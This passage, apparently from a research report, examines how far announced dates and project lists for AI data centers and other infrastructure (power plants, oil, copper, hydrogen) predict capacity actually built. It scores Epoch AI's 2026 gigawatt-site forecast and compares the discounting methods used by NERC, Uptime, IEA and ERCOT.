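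Companies sometimes use a third measure. SpaceX's stock market filing gives 210 MW of "compute power" for the first group of chips at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis. Epoch takes this to mean the AI servers alone, and adds 14% for other computing equipment to get 239 MW of IT power. If site power is 1.4 times IT power, the site would need about 335 MW. The largest of these three figures for the same machines is 60% higher than the smallest. Comparing promised site power with delivered IT power will show a shortfall of 17% to 29% even if the developer delivered everything on time.

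The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch often estimates IT power from the number and size of the cooling units visible from above, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site estimated at 900 MW could easily have 700 MW or 1,200 MW.

### Scoring a dated forecast

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published on November 4, 2025, named five American sites that would probably reach 1 GW of total site power in 2026 and gave a month for each, so outsiders can check the forecast. Epoch based the dates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, so checking them tests an independent tracker as well as the builders. The table compares the forecast with Epoch's latest data, using a ratio of 1.2 for Amazon's site and 1.4 for the others.

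| Site | Forecast month | Last reading below 1 GW | First reading above 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January | 0.75 GW, February 9 | 1.09 GW, March 23 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February | 0.69 GW, April 6 | 1.32 GW, June 15 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March ("borderline") | 0.89 GW, since June 14 | None projected |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | 0.95 GW, November 30 (estimate) | 1.04 GW, January 2027 (projection) |
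| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | July | 0.87 GW, September 10 | 1.15 GW, November 1 (estimate) |

None of the five sites reached 1 GW in its forecast month. Three got there later in the year, one to four months late. The five sites' combined capacity was closer to the forecast. By the end of July, when all five should have passed 1 GW, they had about 4.4 GW, or 88% of the implied minimum of 5 GW. The ratio of actual to forecast capacity is probably lower, because Epoch would have expected the sites due earlier to be well past 1 GW by then.

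The evidence is best for the first two sites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and a separate satellite analysis in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) both date the crossing to March. For the Memphis site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses chip numbers from the SpaceX filing as well as images of cooling equipment and turbines.

Abilene is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch estimated November 1 for those, because Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had the previous September, seven months before Epoch expected Building 3 to open. Epoch's records now put Building 3's opening in May, so the same reasoning would give a later date for Building 8. Cleanview reports that Buildings 3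 and 4 were still not online in June. If the last two buildings were not running by November, the site was still below 1 GW.

In Fayetteville, the last two buildings opened in June, three months later than forecast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists the completed site at 636 MW of IT power and projects no more growth, so by this measure it will never reach 1 GW. The shortfall is probably due more to a change in measurement than to a failure to build. If total power is 1.4 times IT power, the site is 11% short of 1 GW, well within Epoch's margin of error. With a ratio of 1.2, which might suit a company like Microsoft better, it would be 24% short.

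The largest miss is at Prometheus, and it is the hardest to interpret. In January, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported Epoch's projection of more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now estimates 676 MW of IT power for the end of November, or about 950 MW for the whole site. Some of the difference is real delay. In August, twelve of Meta's tent-like buildings there looked finished but were not connected to the gas plants meant to power them.

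Some of the miss comes from a new definition. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April it removed five buildings and a tent from the Prometheus estimate, after an industry expert said they weren't the ones Meta had converted for AI. Epoch has also since lowered its figure for the outcome. In June, *Largest data center compute* put Prometheus at the equivalent of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips in late May, but the current figure for that month is 419,000. A scorer who used the June data would have recorded a much smaller miss, so the outcome needs a saved and dated copy, as the forecast does.

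Epoch has also moved its dates for later years. In November 2025 it expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, and it now projects the second quarter of 2028, a slip of at least seven months. Five sites are too few to derive a correction factor from, particularly since Epoch chose them because they were about to become the largest in the country. But they show that an experienced tracker with satellite images can be several months too optimistic about a date less than nine months away.

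### One site in New Jersey

The slippage is easier to follow at a smaller site. In March 2025 Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced a 300-MW data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The developer DataOne would build it in 20 weeks, according to Nebius's *We're introducing the 300 MW New Jersey region and expanding to Iceland*. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from DataOne's public posts, Nebius's earnings calls and satellite images.

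| Total capacity | Date promised in March 2025 | Delivered | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not by late August 2026 | Nearly 8 months so far |

In June 2025 the first delivery slipped to August. An executive on the project blamed suppliers, whose delays had stretched the first phase from four months to six. In September he said that the full 50-MW building was about to be ready, but images from that month show builders lifting only enough chillers onto the roof to cool 25 MW. The building's shell had gone up very fast, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer, and the second set of chillers was still not in place in mid-December. The site ended the year with about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW.

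After that, power became the main problem. DataOne had planned to run the site on 400 MW of gas engines but then switched to 328 MW of fuel cells, which needed a state air permit, according to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*. The local grid was to supply only about 5 MW. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* showed more chillers on the ground but not connected. In late August, Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* still listed the site at 50 MW of IT power.

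In August the city's planning board approved a large expansion that included the fuel cell plant. The next month the state fined DataOne $1.07 million over temporary gas engines it had been running there, according to *DataOne*, a page from the data company Baxtel. Baxtel's *Nebius* page lists expansions through 2029.

Each milestone slipped further than the one before, and for a different reason. A forecaster who measured the three-month delay on the first 25 MW and applied it to the rest would have expected 100 MW by the end of March 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that finishing 50 MW in 10 or 11 months is still very fast for the industry. The site was late mainly because DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, had promised to finish the 50 MW in four months.

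A count of projects could list the site as operating from 2025, although five-sixths of the 300 MW was still missing in August 2026.

### What opened in 2026

Epoch AI's latest public count, from late November 2026, covers 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of total site power. The total at the start of the year was about 7.5 GW of IT power, according to a September copy of Epoch's data from Globaia (2026), which fills in the months between observations. The increase is about 8 GW of IT power, or 10 to 11 GW of site power, but this is approximate because Epoch may have added sites since September whose capacity was already running before 2026.

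On the same data, IT power grew by 4.5 GW in 2025. Developers therefore added almost twice as much in the first eleven months of 2026 as in all of 2025, even though all five sites in Epoch's forecast missed their dates. Customers have been taking the new space quickly, and by mid-2026 vacancy in the main American markets for rented data center space had fallen to 1.4% (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). A shortage of space is therefore poor evidence that little has opened.

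The world total must be higher than Epoch's, because Epoch's data cover an estimated 46% of the AI computing capacity in use (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Even if the data cover 79%, and the same share of new capacity, developers worldwide added about 13 GW of site power by late November. That is more than the 8 to 11 GW that Sightline expected from its list for the whole year.

Sightline's forecast that 30% to 50% of capacity will be late could still be right, because it covers only the projects on its list, while the 13 GW also includes sites that the list left out, such as those announced before 2024. But a forecaster who halved the 16 GW due in 2026, as the headlines suggested, would have predicted 8 GW for the year and been at least 5 GW too low with a month to go.

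## Why announced dates are wrong, and when the error changes sign

A developer can miss an announced date because it was too optimistic, because it knowingly gave an unrealistic date to avoid losing money or approval, because it had never decided to build, or because it could not get transformers. These causes look the same on a list of projects, but a forecaster needs to tell them apart because habitual optimism will probably produce the same error next year, while a shortage may end.

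The error in a yearly forecast depends on how late projects run, how fast plans are growing, and how much of that year's capacity is already on the list of announced projects. Delays can make the forecast too high, but several years ahead the list can be far too low because it leaves out projects that haven't been announced yet.

### Optimism

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, used the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, even when they know their earlier ones ran late. They noted that it often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating, and cited a study of engineers who were too optimistic about repairs to power stations. They attributed it to planners thinking through the steps of their own project instead of asking how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if nothing important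 goes wrong. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 40% chance of at least one.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on Canadian students. In one experiment, final-year students predicted when they would hand in their theses. On average they predicted 34 days and took 56, and only 30% met their own date. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days. But students who gave later dates tended to finish later (correlation 0.77). If developers are similar, the order in which projects are due is more reliable than the dates.

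In another experiment, students who knew beforehand that the researchers would check their predictions were as optimistic as the rest, so the students weren't just trying to impress the researchers. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task and 7% about past experience.

Reminding students of past assignments did little to reduce the bias in their predictions. The bias almost disappeared when they also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that might happen. Of these students, 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of those who had no such prompting. But the average size of the error, early or late, stayed about the same. A correction like this is therefore more useful for forecasting a total across projects than for forecasting a single project.

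Outsiders overestimated how long the work would take. Students who predicted someone else's finishing time expected an assignment to take 8.5 days on average. It took 6.8, and the students doing it had predicted 5.5. People can be too skeptical of other people's schedules, as they were in the headlines about data centers in 2026.

### Deliberate understatement

Student theses can't show what happens when an early date helps to win a grant or contract. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) that promoters mislead on purpose. Of their 258 transport projects, 86% cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. They reasoned that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low and would improve as forecasters learned, but estimates had not improved in 70 years. They acknowledged that this was not final proof of lying,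 and it is only indirect evidence about dates because the study covers costs.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied that the same pattern can arise from unbiased estimates. Suppose two projects will each take four years, and a planner's estimate for each is equally likely to be three years or five. The estimates are right on average. But if the planner always picks the project with the shorter estimate, that estimate will be three years three times out of four, and the chosen project will run half a year late on average. Project lists probably contain some of this bias. A customer who chooses the builder with the earliest date will often get the builder who most underestimated the job.

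Much of the error can also arise before anyone decides to build. Eliasson's *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024) followed Swedish roads and railways through planning and construction. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between the early and late planning stages, but by only about 7% after the decision to build. A minority of projects accounted for most of the increase.

Selection weakens the statistical evidence that planners lie, but it doesn't explain why some have admitted to it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite interviews in which American transit planners said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

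Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, suggest looking at planners' incentives and their chances to learn. Chemical companies have similar incentives for conventional and first-of-a-kind plants, but they forecast conventional plants more accurately, which points to inexperience as the cause of the larger errors. In a sample of 44 first-of-a-kind plants, construction cost more than twice the initial estimate, and about half the plants were producing less than 75% of their design capacity a year after opening.

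Rail and road projects differ more in their incentives, because rail promoters usually compete for grants while road agencies tend to receive their money in blocks. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But builders also get more practice with roads, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

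### Dates that only hold a place

Some announced dates are barely predictions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the example of computer game companies, which release games often enough to know how long they take but keep announcing dates they miss. They do this to stop people from buying a rival's game. Similarly, a hydrogen or solar developer may announce a date to keep a site, a place in a queue or a claim on a subsidy while it waits to see whether the project will be profitable.

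If many dates are of this kind, a large share of the projects should be withdrawn rather than finish late. The number of queued projects should also fall when holding a place becomes more expensive, because developers who were merely too optimistic would pay the higher deposit but the others would leave. American grid queues fit both predictions, although higher deposits were not the only reason for the recent withdrawals.

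Some lists use the earliest date on which a project could open. Julian Kettle, a mining analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, says this is normal for copper. In *Will a lack of supply growth come back to bite*, he assumed that companies would approve only half of the "possible" mining capacity, and that this half would start an average of three years after the earliest possible date.

### Shortages and changed prices

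An equipment shortage delays otherwise unrelated projects at the same time. Petroleum Review (2006), a trade magazine, warned in its list of large oil projects that delays were likely to grow because the market for equipment and services was tight. With only one or two years of data, a forecaster can't distinguish delays caused by a shortage from those caused by ordinary optimism. Over a longer period, delays caused by a shortage should shrink when supplies recover. Any simulation also has to allow for the fact that these errors don't cancel out across a large pipeline of projects, because the shortage delays many of them together.

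Some delay is sensible. Suppose a solar farm would cost $100 million to build now and $90 million next year, and waiting would cost $6 million in lost profit. The owner would save $4 million by waiting, so even an honest date can slip. The timing of wind and solar farms in EIA's 2013 list was wrong partly because subsidies and costs changed.

If changed prices were the main cause of missed dates, favorable price changes should also bring projects forward. But in 2017, American developers delayed about 13 times as much capacity as they finished early. This isn't quite a fair test, because a developer can postpone a plant for years but can rarely build it much faster than planned. Developers know this when they choose a date, though. If they announce the date they would meet if nothing changed, a forecaster still has to add the expected delay, even if each postponement is sensible.

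| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Similar slippage every year, even where delay costs the developer money | Estimates based on past completion times |
| Deliberate understatement | Larger errors where projects compete for money or approval | Penalties for missed dates |
| Option to build | Many projects disappear instead of arriving late | A higher price for holding a place |
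| Shared shock | Unrelated projects slip in the same months | The end of the shortage |
| Changed prices | Slippage follows costs and subsidies, and some projects move forward | Stable prices and policy |

### Why late projects can leave the total unchanged

When the capacity planned for each year stays constant, projects delayed from the previous year replace those that slip into the next, even if every project is a year late. Petroleum Review made the same point about oil. It estimated that delays of two to three months would cut a year's new capacity by about 20%, which for 2009 meant 0.79 million barrels a day out of a planned 3.95 million. But 20% of the capacity planned for 2008, or 0.64 million barrels a day, would arrive in 2009 instead, so the net loss would be only 4%.

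In a growing industry, the capacity that slips in comes from an earlier and smaller plan. Let P be the capacity originally planned for a given year. If plans grow at a rate g, the plan for d years earlier was P ÷ (1 + g)^d. If every project is d years late and developers eventually build a share s of them, they add s × P ÷ (1 + g)^d in the given year. Dividing by P gives:

Realisation ratio = s ÷ (1 + g)^d.

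Suppose plans grow by 50% a year and every project is one year late. If developers build everything, the ratio of what is built in a year to what was planned for that year is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If they build only 70%, it is 0.47. If plans stay constant, the delay doesn't affect the ratio, which equals s, the share that developers build. If plans shrink by 20% a year and developers build everything a year late, the ratio rises to 1.25, because projects due at the end of the boom are finished in years when less was planned.

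The ratio alone can't show whether developers are finishing projects late or dropping them. At 50% growth, a ratio of 0.47 could mean that they build 70% of their projects a year late, or all of them nearly two years late. The formula also assumes that every project is delayed by the same amount. If half the capacity arrives on time and half arrives two years late, the average delay is still one year, but the ratio is 0.72 instead of 0.67.

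### How delayed projects swell the next year's plan

The formula uses original dates, but most published lists move a late project to its new year, alongside projects first scheduled for that year. Suppose developers propose 10 GW of new projects for each year, and a fifth of everything listed for a year slips to the next. The list for each year settles at 12.5 GW, of which 2.5 GW is late. Developers build everything they propose, at 10 GW a year, but the realisation ratio measured one year ahead is always 80%.

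That ratio would stay at 80% even if new plans grew by 50% a year, because it depends only on the share that slips. This may be why most of the one-year ratios for American power plants are close together, even though the plans have grown a great deal.

Some of that growth may come from the delays. If all 11 GW planned for 2025 but not completed that year moved to 2026, it made up 13% of the 86 GW planned for 2026.

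### Why lists thin out in later years

Most project lists include fewer projects for later years. The 2006 list in Petroleum Review had 29 oil projects due that year, 13 due in 2010, 7 in 2011, 3 in 2012 and 2 in 2013. About 50 others had no date. Chris Skrebowski, who compiled the list, used data like this to forecast that world oil flows would peak by 2011.

Instead, a surge in American output, much of it from shale, quieted talk of a peak, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Companies can drill a shale well in months, and each produces far less than the list's minimum of 50,000 barrels a day, so the list could hardly have included them. PE Media Network's *Learning from oil's supercycle miss* describes a similar error around 2020, when bank analysts warned that low investment in slow projects would cause a shortage by the mid-2020s. No shortage came, and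 output in 2025 was about 106 million barrels a day.

A list that includes more projects can err in the other direction, by forecasting too much supply. Leonardo Maugeri, a former oil executive, studied most of the world's oil projects field by field, including shale, and expected capacity to reach 110 million barrels a day by 2020, according to Oil Change International's *Bye bye peak oil*. Output was still below that in 2025, though capacity can exceed output.

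Lists also miss projects in slow industries. Kettle reports that "off-radar" projects provided 14% of copper supply by 2014, after ten years of boom. A ten-year list of mines should be nearly complete, because a copper mine takes 17 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to S&P figures in MQ World. The 14% is a share of all supply, so the projects' share of the growth was much larger. If supply grew by 30% over the decade, they equaled about 60% of the increase.

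Companies can often expand an existing mine faster than they can open a new one. *Copper supply gap*, an opinion article, attributes almost all of a recent narrowing in the IEA's projected shortage to expansions and life extensions. It warns that companies can't rely on these forever, so unlisted additions may not continue.

Forecasts of a copper shortage tend to place it just after the years with many listed projects. Kettle expected production to fall from 2024 without further investment. S&P Global (2021) forecast strong growth to 2025 and then a shortfall in 2026–2030. The newer S&P projection has mined supply peaking in 2030 if companies add no new projects. CRU, a research company, puts the long-term gap at just over 6 million tonnes, which is in line with past gaps, according to *Copper mining, like politics, is now the art of the possible*. The CRU estimate is therefore weak evidence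 of an unusual shortage.

### Where the error changes sign

Delay and cancellation make a list too high, while missing projects make it too low. To combine them, let the listed share be the part of a year's eventual plan that is already on the list. Then:

Realisation ratio = s ÷ ((1 + g)^d × listed share).

The table applies this to a hypothetical technology that developers can build quickly. They have planned 10 GW for the current year, and plans grow by 20% a year. Developers build 80% of the projects, each one year late.

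| Years ahead | Eventual plan (GW) | Listed share | On the list now (GW) | Built (GW) | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 95% | 11.4 | 8.0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 80% | 11.5 | 9.6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 50% | 8.6 | 11.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 25% | 5.2 | 13.8 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 10% | 2.5 | 16.6 | 6.67 |

Annual additions double, but the list seems to show them leveling off for a year and then collapsing. The error changes sign between the second and third years, when the listed share falls below 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2). Applying the first year's ratio to every year would make the later forecasts worse, cutting the fifth-year forecast from 2.5 GW to 1.7 GW when developers will build 16.6 GW.

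If the list also gave new dates to late projects, the current year's 10 GW would reappear in the first row, raising next year's total to 21.4 GW and lowering the ratio to 0.37. The near-term forecast would be too high by an even larger amount, but the later rows wouldn't change.

When the error changes sign depends on how far in advance developers announce their projects. For American solar farms due in 2025, the listed total was slightly too low in March 2024 and much too high by June 2025, so the change came less than two years before the end of 2025.

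For a technology that takes longer to build, the error changes sign later, or not at all within the forecast. If developers had already listed every project due in the next five years, the ratio in the example would be 0.67 in all five. An empty list of reactors for 2031 would mean that few or none will open that year, because hardly any builders could start one now and finish it in time. Solar farms take less time to build, so an empty list for 2031 would be almost no help in predicting how many will open.

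## How existing forecasts treat unbuilt capacity

A list of planned projects can overstate next year's capacity and understate capacity in 2031, so forecasters have to decide how far to rely on it. Most treat unbuilt projects in one of five ways.

| Treatment | What it assumes | How it usually fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | Developers build the whole list on time and at full size, and nothing else | Too high for the next few years, and sometimes too low after that | The Texas grid operator's unadjusted forecast of April 2026 |
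| Count only projects past a set stage | Projects past that stage open on time and the others never open | Some advanced projects still fail, and later years look empty | Official assessments of the North American grid |
| Apply one flat discount | All projects have the same odds, and the odds don't change | Wrong for any part of the list, and for the total when the mix changes | Uptime Institute's 25% rule for data centers |
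| Judge each project | Analysts can tell good projects from bad ones | Outsiders can't easily check the judgments | The International Energy Agency's sorting of hydrogen projects |
| Leave plans out | Past growth continues | Misses changes that the plans would have revealed | Epoch AI's trend in the largest data center |

Totals of announced capacity are easy to find, and readers often use them as forecasts, though few people would defend doing so.

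### Counting only projects past a set stage

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compares supply with demand over the next ten years. It sorts planned power plants into three tiers. Tier 1 includes plants that are under construction or have a signed interconnection agreement or a contract to sell their power. Tier 2 plants have completed some of the grid operator's studies or have asked for an interconnection agreement. Tier 3 is the rest of the queue for grid connection. The only planned plants in NERC's main measure of future supply are those in Tier 1, and a broader measure adds Tier 2.

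Developers have withdrawn about as much of the capacity covered by signed agreements as they have built, so a plant that qualifies for Tier 1 through its agreement alone has had roughly even odds of opening. Tier 1 doesn't distinguish these plants from those under construction, which have much better odds.

The cut-off also makes supply look scarce in later years. The developer of a solar farm that will open in eight years has probably not signed any agreements yet, so Tier 1 can't include it. Meanwhile, the forecast still counts growing demand and the closure of old plants, so a shortage near the end of the ten years is partly due to the counting rule. This may suit NERC, which wants to warn of shortages early, but Tier 1 is a poor estimate of the most likely total.

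EIA's long-term outlook uses a cut-off only for the near future. It assumes that plants under construction or otherwise firmly committed will be built, and a model then adds whatever else would meet demand at the lowest cost. This provides estimates for years with no committed plants, but they depend on assumptions about costs and policy. EIA's outlooks from the early 2010s projected far less solar than developers built.

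The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts no more than two years ahead, so EIA can rely more on what developers report. Even so, its November forecast for solar in 2026 was well below what developers had planned at the start of the year, and some of them had probably changed their dates in the meantime.

Excluding less certain projects from a forecast doesn't correct the dates of those that remain. Epoch AI lists a planned data center only if builders are already working on it and seem reasonably likely to finish. Oracle's New Mexico campus met that standard, yet Epoch expects the whole site to be complete before SemiAnalysis expects it to have any power.

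### One flat discount

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 proposals, announced from 2021 through 2025, for data centers above 100 MW. Together they would need 306 GW. Uptime, which certifies data centers, expects that developers will build half of the proposals and that half of those will reach their planned power. It therefore expects about 77 GW, or 25% of the planned power, to be used.

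The choice of discount greatly affects the forecast. By Uptime's figures, the projects on the full list would use a third of North America's electricity, compared with 8.4% after discounting.

The arithmetic behind the 25% figure is questionable because it counts nothing from data centers that open but never reach their planned power. If all the proposals are the same size and these data centers reach half of their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5% of the plan, or about 115 GW.

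Uptime bases its estimate of the share that developers will build on the status of proposals from 2021 through 2024. Developers had cancelled only 3%, but 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled. Uptime expects developers to abandon or shrink the combined 51%. However, a stalled project can restart, and a smaller one still adds capacity. There is less evidence on how many will reach full power, since only 12% of the proposals had opened even their early phases.

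The rule also has no date attached. It gives 77 GW eventually, which doesn't help someone who needs a figure for 2028.

A flat discount can be accurate for a total but badly wrong for individual projects. Uptime's list includes Data City, the 5-GW Texas campus where SemiAnalysis found no sign of work. The rule counts 25% of its capacity, or 1.25 GW, the same share it would count for a campus that is already half built. If these errors cancel out, the total will still be accurate, but the forecast for Texas may be wrong.

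The total could also be wrong, because the list is changing quickly. Proposals from 2025 make up 181 GW, more than those of the previous four years combined, and seven huge campuses account for 45 GW of the full list. A discount based on the older proposals will be too small if the new ones are more speculative.

### Judging each project

The IEA sorts hydrogen projects by how likely they are to operate by 2030. Its 2025 review found that developers had announced 37 million tonnes of annual production for 2030. About 4 million of that would come from plants that were operating or had committed funding. The IEA judged that another 6 million had strong potential to be available by 2030 if governments did enough to create demand.

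The IEA's grouping is more informative than a flat discount because it separates funded plants from those that have only been announced. But "strong potential" isn't a probability, so a forecaster who wants an expected total has to choose a probability for each group. If the three groups in the 2025 review have a 90%, 50% and 5% chance of opening by 2030, the expected output is about 8 million tonnes. With chances of 70%, 25% and zero, it is about 4 million. Two forecasters who accept all of the IEA's judgments could therefore differ by a factor of two.

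The condition about demand makes the middle group hard to score. If most of those plants are still unbuilt in 2030, the IEA may have misjudged them, or governments may have done too little. The condition also makes the plants likely to succeed or fail together, so the outcome could be far from the average.

Commercial trackers such as SemiAnalysis usually keep their judgments private, so an outsider can't see which projects they moved to later years or how often they were right.

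### Leaving plans out of the fit

In a June 2026 chart, Epoch AI tracks the world's largest AI data center by computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. It identifies each site that set a new record and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the past records, which gives growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch says it used ten past observations, but its table lists nine. A line fitted to those nine gives the same rate.

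The sizes and dates are estimates, so Epoch repeated the calculation 1,000 times, varying them at random each time before picking out the record holders. The middle 90% of runs gave growth rates between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch calls this an illustrative range rather than a true confidence interval.

Epoch plots five planned records on the same chart but doesn't use them in the fit. The last column below extends the line fitted to the nine past records.

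| Planned record | Expected date | Planned size (million H100 equivalents) | Past trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | June 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | November 2027 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Epoch presents its trend line separately from its forecasts for individual sites, and the two disagree. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but by September of that year the trend line is more than three times the level of Colossus 2. Epoch expects the record for the largest site to return to the trend around the start of 2028, though Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would still be 20% to 30% below the line.

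To check the trend against the plans, Epoch reviewed the known sites that could plausibly set a record and concluded that growth is unlikely to exceed the current trend through 2028. The plans give a better upper limit on growth than a lower one, because Epoch considers delays more likely than early openings.

#### What would happen if the planned sites entered the fit

A line fitted to all 14 points, past and planned, gives growth of about 2.9 times a year instead of 3.3. If the last three sites each open a year late and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 2.1. These sites have so much influence because they come much later than the other points, and points at the ends of a line affect its slope most.

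A reader who saw only the 2.9 couldn't tell how much of it came from observed growth and how much from developers' schedules. The usual error range would also be misleading, because the regression would treat a site planned for 2028 as measured data.

Epoch's data run to 2030 but probably include the largest sites only through 2028. Extending the fit through 2030 would make it worse. It would show growth slowing sharply, mainly because developers haven't announced the sites that will set the later records.

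#### The largest of several uncertain sites

The largest of several size estimates tends to be too high, because a site can top the list either by being the largest or by being overestimated. For sites that aren't setting records, Epoch expects its size estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time. If five sites were the same size and their estimates had independent errors of this size, the largest estimate would typically be about 40% too high. Dates have the same problem, since the site that seems likely to take the record first often has the most unrealistic schedule.

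But a record can also be less late than the sites that might set it. Suppose developers plan three equally large sites for January 2028, and each has an even chance of opening on time or a year late. The average delay per site is six months. The record is late only if all three sites are late. If the delays are independent, this happens one time in eight, so the record's average delay is a month and a half. Moving the forecast date of the record six months later, to match the average site delay, would overcorrect.

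Having several planned sites protects a forecast against a delay at one of them, unless that site is much larger than the rest or the same shortage delays them all. Cedar Rapids and Hyperion are nearly the same size and are due seven weeks apart, so either could roughly replace the other. No other site on Epoch's list could replace Goodnight in October 2027.

Errors in past data can still distort a trend that leaves out plans. Two of the nine past records belonged to Meta's Prometheus, but Epoch has since cut its estimate of that site's size in May 2026 by almost half, which makes it too small for a record. Dropping both points changes this trend little, raising the growth rate from 3.3 to 3.5.

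#### When the trend itself was too low

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) also excluded 113 of the 825 systems in their database because they were still only planned in March 2025. They fitted their trends to 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. Among these, performance had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, and power needs had doubled every year.

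They then started from Colossus, the leading system in March 2025 at 300 MW, and assumed that these rates would continue. By 2030 the leading system would need about 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware. They used announcements only to check whether this was plausible, for instance by comparing the $200 billion with OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate project over four years.

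The projection for the leading system was about 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027. Colossus 2 had about 1.3 GW by mid-June 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because one data center can contain several separate AI supercomputers, but the projection seems to have been too low by about half after only 15 months.

Announced plans would have helped here. Pilz and colleagues noted that several companies had already announced data centers of more than a gigawatt, at a time when nobody had publicly reported an existing campus of that size. Those announcements were good evidence that growth might speed up, even though they were poor evidence of exact dates. A forecaster can leave planned sites out of the regression and still revise the forecast when many of them are already under construction and far above the trend line.

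### How Texas changed its method

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has a pipeline of customers rather than power plants. Data centers, factories and other large users request power from their local utilities, which report the requests to ERCOT. In less than two years, ERCOT has gone from discounting these requests, to publishing them almost unadjusted, to counting only those that have reached a certain stage.

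ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) made three adjustments based on recent projects.

| Adjustment | Where the number came from | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by 180 days | Average delay of projects with in-service dates from 2022 through 2024 | All large loads reported by utilities |
| Cut to 49.8% | Peak use as a share of requested power at data centers from the same years | Data centers, except cryptocurrency mines |
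| Cut to 55.4% | Share of earlier officer-letter projects due in 2024 that had connected | Loads without a signed agreement, which a utility officer had vouched for by letter |

ERCOT multiplied the two cuts, so a data center with only an officer's letter counted for 27.6% of its requested power (0.498 × 0.554). A factory with a signed contract counted in full, but with a half-year delay. The 27.6% is close to Uptime's 25%, but ERCOT based its factors on measured outcomes and varied them by project type.

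According to Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, the utilities' reports implied 208 GW of demand in 2030, which ERCOT adjusted down to 138 GW. The reduction is only a third because both totals seem to include ordinary demand, which ERCOT didn't discount.

The 49.8% is probably too low for a site's later years, because a data center that opened in 2024 may still have been installing computers when ERCOT measured its peak. The 55.4% comes from a single year and is a share of loads rather than megawatts. A load due in December 2024 that connected in May 2025 would also have counted as a failure in that figure, because ERCOT published the forecast in April. ERCOT then delayed the remaining loads by 180 days in the forecast, so it partly counted the same lateness twice.

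These problems make the forecast too low, but new requests could make it too high. Ascend reports that ERCOT's queue of large loads has grown by more than 200 GW since 2024. If the newer requests are more speculative, fewer than 55.4% of them will connect.

#### The 368-GW forecast

Under new state requirements, ERCOT (2026) filed a preliminary peak demand forecast in April 2026 of about 368 GW for 2032, more than four times the record of 85.5 GW set in August 2023. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the forecast was higher than the growth ERCOT expected. Utility Dive reported that even for 2026 the filing had about 112 GW, while ERCOT was separately projecting a summer peak of 90.5 to 98 GW.

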